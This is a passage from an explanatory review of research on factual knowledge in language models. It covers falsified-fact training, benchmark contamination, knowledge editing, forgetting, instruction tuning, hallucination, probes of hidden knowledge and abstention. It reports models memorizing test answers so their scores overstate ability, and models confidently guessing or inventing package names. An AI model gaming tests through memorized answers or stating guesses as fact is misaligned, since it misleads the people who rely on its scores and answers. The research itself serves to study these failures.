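| Finding names in text (CoNLL2003) | 91.37 | 91.22 | 91.18 |
| Finding relations in text (ACE2005) | 72.93 | 73.12 | 73.86 |
| Answering questions (Natural Questions) | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
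| Checking claims (FEVER) | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
| General language understanding (GLUE) | 80.26 | 80.07 | 80.18 |

The false facts cut the LAMA score by more than half but hardly changed scores on the later tasks. None of the differences on those tasks was statistically significant. Five runs per model may be too few to detect a small effect, but no average fell by more than 0.4 points.

Cao and colleagues found much the same with two models that take in facts directly from Wikidata, K-Adapter and ERNIE (unrelated to Baidu's models of that name). The exception was ERNIE on FewRel, a test of recognizing relations, where its score fell from 88.41 to 86.88 and 85.15. FewRel and the vectors that represent people and things in ERNIE both use relations from Wikidata. A simple program that compared these vectors and ignored the text scored 69.67, so ERNIE's input revealed many of the answers.

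In the question-answering and claim-checking tests, Cao and colleagues gave the models the correct source document for each question or claim, so a model could find the information there and had little need to recall it. This makes the results less surprising than they look. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that correct facts in the training data matter little for tasks that supply the necessary information. A good score on such tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model has its facts right. The team did not test much larger models, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

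The study also relies on LAMA, which the group had criticized in two earlier papers, to show that the false facts affected what BERT had learned. LAMA is easier to defend here than for ranking different models, because the three BERTs have the same design and are tested with the same prompts and names. But swapping entities also changes which answers are common. If the new text replaced London with a small town throughout, BERT's default guess for a birthplace would change, and its LAMA score would fall even for facts it would never have learned from the true text. The 16.56-point drop therefore includes both facts BERT no longer learned and guesses that no longer happened to be right. Asking the models trained on false text for the false facts is a cleaner test, but the paper gives only a few examples. In one, BERT completes "Lorde was born in" with "Disney" after training on text in which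 Lorde replaced Cicero and Disney replaced Rome.

### Test questions in the training data

Training text can also contain the test itself, a problem called benchmark contamination. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), this can happen by accident, as when developers collect web pages that discuss the questions, or on purpose to raise a score. Paraphrased and translated questions also count as contamination, so it is hard to find by searching for exact matches.

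*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found strong evidence that some models anyone can download had seen test questions in training. The researchers gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers, reproducing 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is severe, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

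Models are not always more accurate on test questions they have seen before. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, whose answer options a model could reproduce word for word. Three models with about seven billion parameters each were 47.2% less accurate on these questions than on the rest. The memorized questions do not seem to be harder, since most are missing from a well-known selection of difficult MMLU questions. But a model can memorize the options without learning which one is right, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways.

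Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoids this difficulty by controlling which questions a model sees. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. He trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on every task. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the tasks left the effect almost unchanged, at 3.21 to 10.31 points. These gains depend on how Singh trained the models, so they cannot be used to correct contaminated scores in general.

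The group around Cao and Han had already proposed a remedy that goes beyond rewording. *StructEval* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) replaces each test question with many questions about the same subject. For example, a language model derives the topic "apple cultivars" from the question "Which one is not a variety of apple?" It then uses Wikipedia passages to write questions at six levels, from remembering a fact to applying, evaluating and creating. Further questions come from Wikidata triples about the main concepts, with wrong options of the same type as the right answer. This method expanded MMLU from 13,100 questions to 168,900. Human checkers reviewed samples of 200 questions per benchmark and found that 94.5 to 98% contained the correct answer.

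To test the method, Cao and colleagues deliberately trained models on the original test questions and compared them with models trained on other multiple-choice questions. For Llama 2 13B, the results in percent were:

| Version of MMLU | Trained on other questions | Trained on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.27 | 90.98 |
| Paraphrased | 58.20 | 86.05 |
| Options in a new order | 58.94 | 78.04 |
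| StructEval | 56.53 | 57.32 |

The model had learned the answers to particular questions and almost nothing about the surrounding subjects. StructEval protects against this only while its own questions stay out of the training data, so the team wants to keep generating new ones. StructEval also made rankings of 13 models more consistent. The most common complete ranking appeared in 33.17% of random selections of MMLU subjects, compared with 1.24% for the original questions. Part of that gain may come from having about 13 times as many questions. The published experiments cover only multiple-choice tests, with questions written by GPT-3.5.

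### Consistency in current models

Current models still give inconsistent answers to simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that three of the four vary the wording, objects or layout of the first. To limit contamination, the team wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them.

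The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four versions right on repeated tries, these five passed an average of 85.8% of the groups (range 80.5 to 92.4%). They solved every group when Kelly and colleagues gave them several chances, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison passed 18.6% of the groups.

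Part of the drop comes from requiring several right answers in a row. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception, which have little to do with stored facts, caused 73% of the wrong answers. A current model may be more or less consistent when a user asks for the capital of "America" instead of "the U.S.".

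## How facts are learned, kept and used, and why models guess

A test like LAMA measures what a finished model can answer on one occasion. In *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, Cao and colleagues place such tests in a cycle of five stages: acquisition, representation, probing, editing and application. One of their examples is the name of the British prime minister, which changed from Liz Truss to Rishi Sunak in October 2022. This fact is convenient to follow through the stages because many texts state it and it soon goes out of date.

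### One fact through five stages

A model can learn the fact from ordinary text. If enough news articles name the prime minister, learning to predict words adjusts the model's parameters so that it favors the right name. But nobody controls which facts the model picks up, and Cao and colleagues say the mechanism is mostly unclear. Studies they review found that RoBERTa learns grammar quickly and facts about the world slowly, and that longer training does not always add knowledge. Developers can instead teach a model from structured data, for example by hiding one part of a triple and having the model predict it. This gives them more control, but good databases are expensive and limited, and most methods suit only one kind of knowledge. Cao and colleagues call for methods that work for many kinds without making the model forget what it learned before.

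To find where a model represents a fact, researchers can interfere with its activations. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. After the model answers a query correctly, researchers add noise so that it fails, then restore the original activations in one component at a time to see which components bring the answer back. From this and similar work, Cao and colleagues conclude that facts are associated with feed-forward modules, the parts of a network that process each word position separately, in the middle or higher layers. They caution that the evidence covers only certain models and kinds of knowledge.

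Wang and colleagues also review a competing view that the connections between components hold facts. In one account of how a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", feed-forward modules add information about Ireland, the relation "capital of" moves to the last word position, and attention heads, which pass information between positions, extract "Dublin" in later layers. If this view is right, the prime minister's name may not be stored in any single place.

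The group had studied probing more than any other stage. Besides the problems with prompts and names, the survey notes that simple and complex probes of a model's activations can give conflicting results. It calls reliable probing an open problem.

When the prime minister changes, retraining a large model to correct one name would cost far too much. A good edit should work on an existing model, leave other facts alone, and hold for rewordings and related facts. A model that now names Sunak should also stop calling Truss the prime minister. Cao and colleagues sort the methods into four families:

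| Family | How it would replace Truss with Sunak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | Train on the new fact, but limit how far the parameters can move | Even small changes can alter many other answers |
| Memory-based | Store the new fact separately and use it when a question matches | Some versions leave the model's own knowledge unchanged, so other tasks do not benefit |
| Meta-learning | Train a second network to calculate the parameter changes | Related facts may come out wrong |
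| Locate and edit | Find the parameters that hold the fact and overwrite them | Assumes that facts have a definite location, which is unconfirmed |

The survey also criticizes how researchers test for side effects. Most check rewordings of the edited fact and a sample of unrelated facts of the same kind. If someone edits the populations of several countries, the model's answer about which country has the most people may also have to change, and these tests wouldn't check whether it did. In 2024, Wang and colleagues cited studies in which edits failed to carry over to questions that require several steps. For example, a model edited to name Sunak as prime minister might still give Truss's husband as the prime minister's spouse. They also cited studies in which editing damaged a model's general abilities.

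In the last stage, people use the model as a database or for other tasks. It covers more subjects than a structured database, but Cao and colleagues judge it far from ready to replace one, since a structured database is easier to correct and gives definite answers. They also report that stored knowledge is widely considered a main reason for the models' success on other tasks. The group's experiment with falsified facts, published the same year, suggests that the importance of stored knowledge depends on whether the task supplies the information.

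The survey contains no new experiments, but it adds a view of how the stages depend on each other. For instance, locate-and-edit methods depend on the claim that facts are stored in specific places in a model, and an unreliable probe cannot show whether an edit worked. Wang and colleagues call it the survey most similar to theirs and say that they focus instead on the mechanisms underlying each stage. Their survey organizes the field by how models use knowledge and by how that knowledge changes over time, including in groups of models that exchange information.

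### Learning and forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Yet language models retain a great deal from their training text. To find out why, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught BERT and GPT-2 facts from 23 relations, one relation at a time, and then repeated the cycle. Each relation had 10,000 Wikidata facts, and each fact was worded in five ways. The team tested the models after every step and plotted a forgetting curve for each relation, showing how accuracy on it rose and fell as the model learned the others.

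They first tried untrained models with random parameters. Accuracy on a relation usually fell quickly, often to zero, once the model moved on to the next one, and further cycles hardly helped. Where some accuracy remained, it was higher the more the answers of the relation just learned resembled those of the tested relation, with an average correlation above 0.9 for almost all relations. This looks like the default guessing the group had found in 2021. A model that has just learned official languages will probably also answer with a language when asked for someone's native language, and it will sometimes be right.

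Pretrained models, which had already learned from ordinary text, also forgot at first, but their accuracy improved with each cycle until they retained all the relations. The team also trained a BERT from scratch and tested copies saved during training. The model went from forgetting to retaining within the first 80,000 of 1.5 million training steps, and longer training strengthened its retention. Pretraining may help partly because many of the same facts appear in the Wikipedia text that BERT had trained on. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the untrained models failed to keep even facts they had seen in cycle after cycle.

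Related facts interfered with each other. Accuracy on official languages fell further when the model then learned native and working languages than when it learned occupations and record labels. Sometimes accuracy on a relation collapsed after one step and recovered after the next. Most collapses came after the model learned a relation with few possible answers, such as "continent", which has seven. Mixing several relations in each step made the collapses rarer and less severe.

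Training a model on record labels cannot teach it anyone's citizenship, so if its accuracy on citizenship returns after that training, much of the knowledge must have survived the collapse. A model can therefore fail a test on facts that its parameters still hold. Cao and colleagues expected the same patterns in larger models but lacked the computing resources to check.

### What instruction tuning teaches

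After pretraining, developers usually train a model on instructions paired with good responses. This step, called instruction tuning, turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. In *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024), Ren, Cao and colleagues, including Han, asked whether it also adds facts.

Han and colleagues gave Llama 2 and Mistral models multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, along with a few solved examples. Using the questions a model got wrong, they tuned one copy of it on the correct answers and another on its own wrong answers. The copy tuned on wrong answers did better in 45 of 48 comparisons. Its average advantage was 5.25 percentage points on new questions from the same source, 9.78 on other questions in the same field and 6.97 on questions in other fields. On history questions from MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 50.11% after tuning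 on its own wrong answers and 29.35% after tuning on the correct ones.

Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it already knows, and that training it on facts that conflict with that knowledge does harm. When they added the necessary facts to the training questions, so that the model did not have to learn them, the average score of three models rose from 35.59% to 42.79%. But the best results most often came from training on a mixture of correct answers and the model's own wrong ones, so the study doesn't support training on wrong answers alone. It covers only multiple-choice questions, and mostly models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

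### Wrong answers and honesty

A database returns nothing if it contains no matching triple, but a language model "will always 'guess' the answers", Cao and colleagues write in the survey, even when it never learned the fact. They mention rejecting low-probability answers as a simple remedy, but still consider the problem open. They discuss it in terms of reliability and hallucination, the usual term for fluent but false output. Connecting it with honesty is an inference from their work and requires some care, because a false answer can have several causes.

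Suppose someone asks a model in November 2022 who the British prime minister is, and it answers "Liz Truss". Its training text may end in September and so contain nothing about Rishi Sunak's appointment in October. Or the text may include the news, but the model fails to recall it. Neither failure is dishonest in itself, since the model may be giving the answer its parameters most strongly support. The answer is dishonest if the model has usable signs of doubt but states the name as plain fact, when it should have expressed the doubt or abstained.

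A correct answer can be dishonest in the same way if it is a lucky guess, so accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. Training a model to give its own wrong answers, as Ren and colleagues did, might even bring its statements closer to what it holds while making them less accurate.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors both to pretraining and to how developers score models.

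The argument about pretraining compares producing a true statement with recognizing one. Take a collection that is half true statements and half plausible false ones, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is how often the model produces false statements, and errᵢᵢᵥ is how often it wrongly sorts statements into valid and false. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching actual frequencies at the threshold, and it is usually small after pretraining. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the right date looks no different from the 364 wrong ones. Sorting is then close to chance, errᵢᵢᵥ approaches one half, and almost every date the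 model produces is wrong.

For facts without a pattern, the share that appears exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains errors about obscure people much better than errors about the prime minister, whose name appears often. Hallucination is still avoidable despite this bound. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language.

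Later training could teach models to abstain more often, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong, as LAMA does, and give no credit for abstaining.

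They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 60% sure would gain an average of 0.6 points from correct answers and lose 3.6 from mistakes, so it should abstain. The argument shows what current scoring rewards, but how much of the guessing that scoring causes is harder to establish. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

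### Facts that models hold but do not state

Models sometimes give wrong answers about facts they have in some form. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

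The score can come from the model's output or from inside the model. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B ranked only three of eight pairs of answers correctly when scored by the probability of generating each answer, and five when it had to say whether each answer was true. A linear probe that read its activations ranked all eight correctly.

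Across all questions, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other facts, so it could not have memorized the answers. Still, recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, and a probe may find information that the model never uses. A model that cannot produce a name in 1,000 attempts is hardly concealing it. Calling this dishonest would require evidence that the model could have given the answer but gave another.

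### Knowing when to abstain

To abstain at the right time, a model needs a usable signal of what it does not know. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways to get one, such as using the probability of the answer, asking the model how confident it is, or adding the option "none of the above". The methods often contradicted each other. For Mistral 7B on a test of common sense, asking for confidence and adding the extra option gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions. Individual methods were also unstable, and just reordering the answer options changed many verdicts. Some methods were less consistent on a 70-billion-parameter model than on models with one or three billion. For these models, reliable probing and reliable refusal, which the survey lists as open problems, were still unsolved in 2025.

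Models can now decline to answer instead of guessing, but they differ widely in how often they do. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while the two Gemini models abstained in about 6% of responses, the three Claude models in 36 to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%.

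The team then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so that every option was wrong. The models abstained only 5.05 percentage points more often on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as an error when the correct answer is among the options. This is too strict for judging honesty, because the questions come from specialized papers, and a model that doesn't know a finding is right to abstain even when the correct answer is listed. ChatGPT Astra abstained most and was also the most accurate when it did answer, which suggests that it avoided at least some questions it would have got wrong.

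A model that often refuses to answer can still invent things when it does answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the requests, yet 5.02% of the packages it did name were invented, the highest share among the five models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share, 3.63%, which was almost the same as the best result from 2024.
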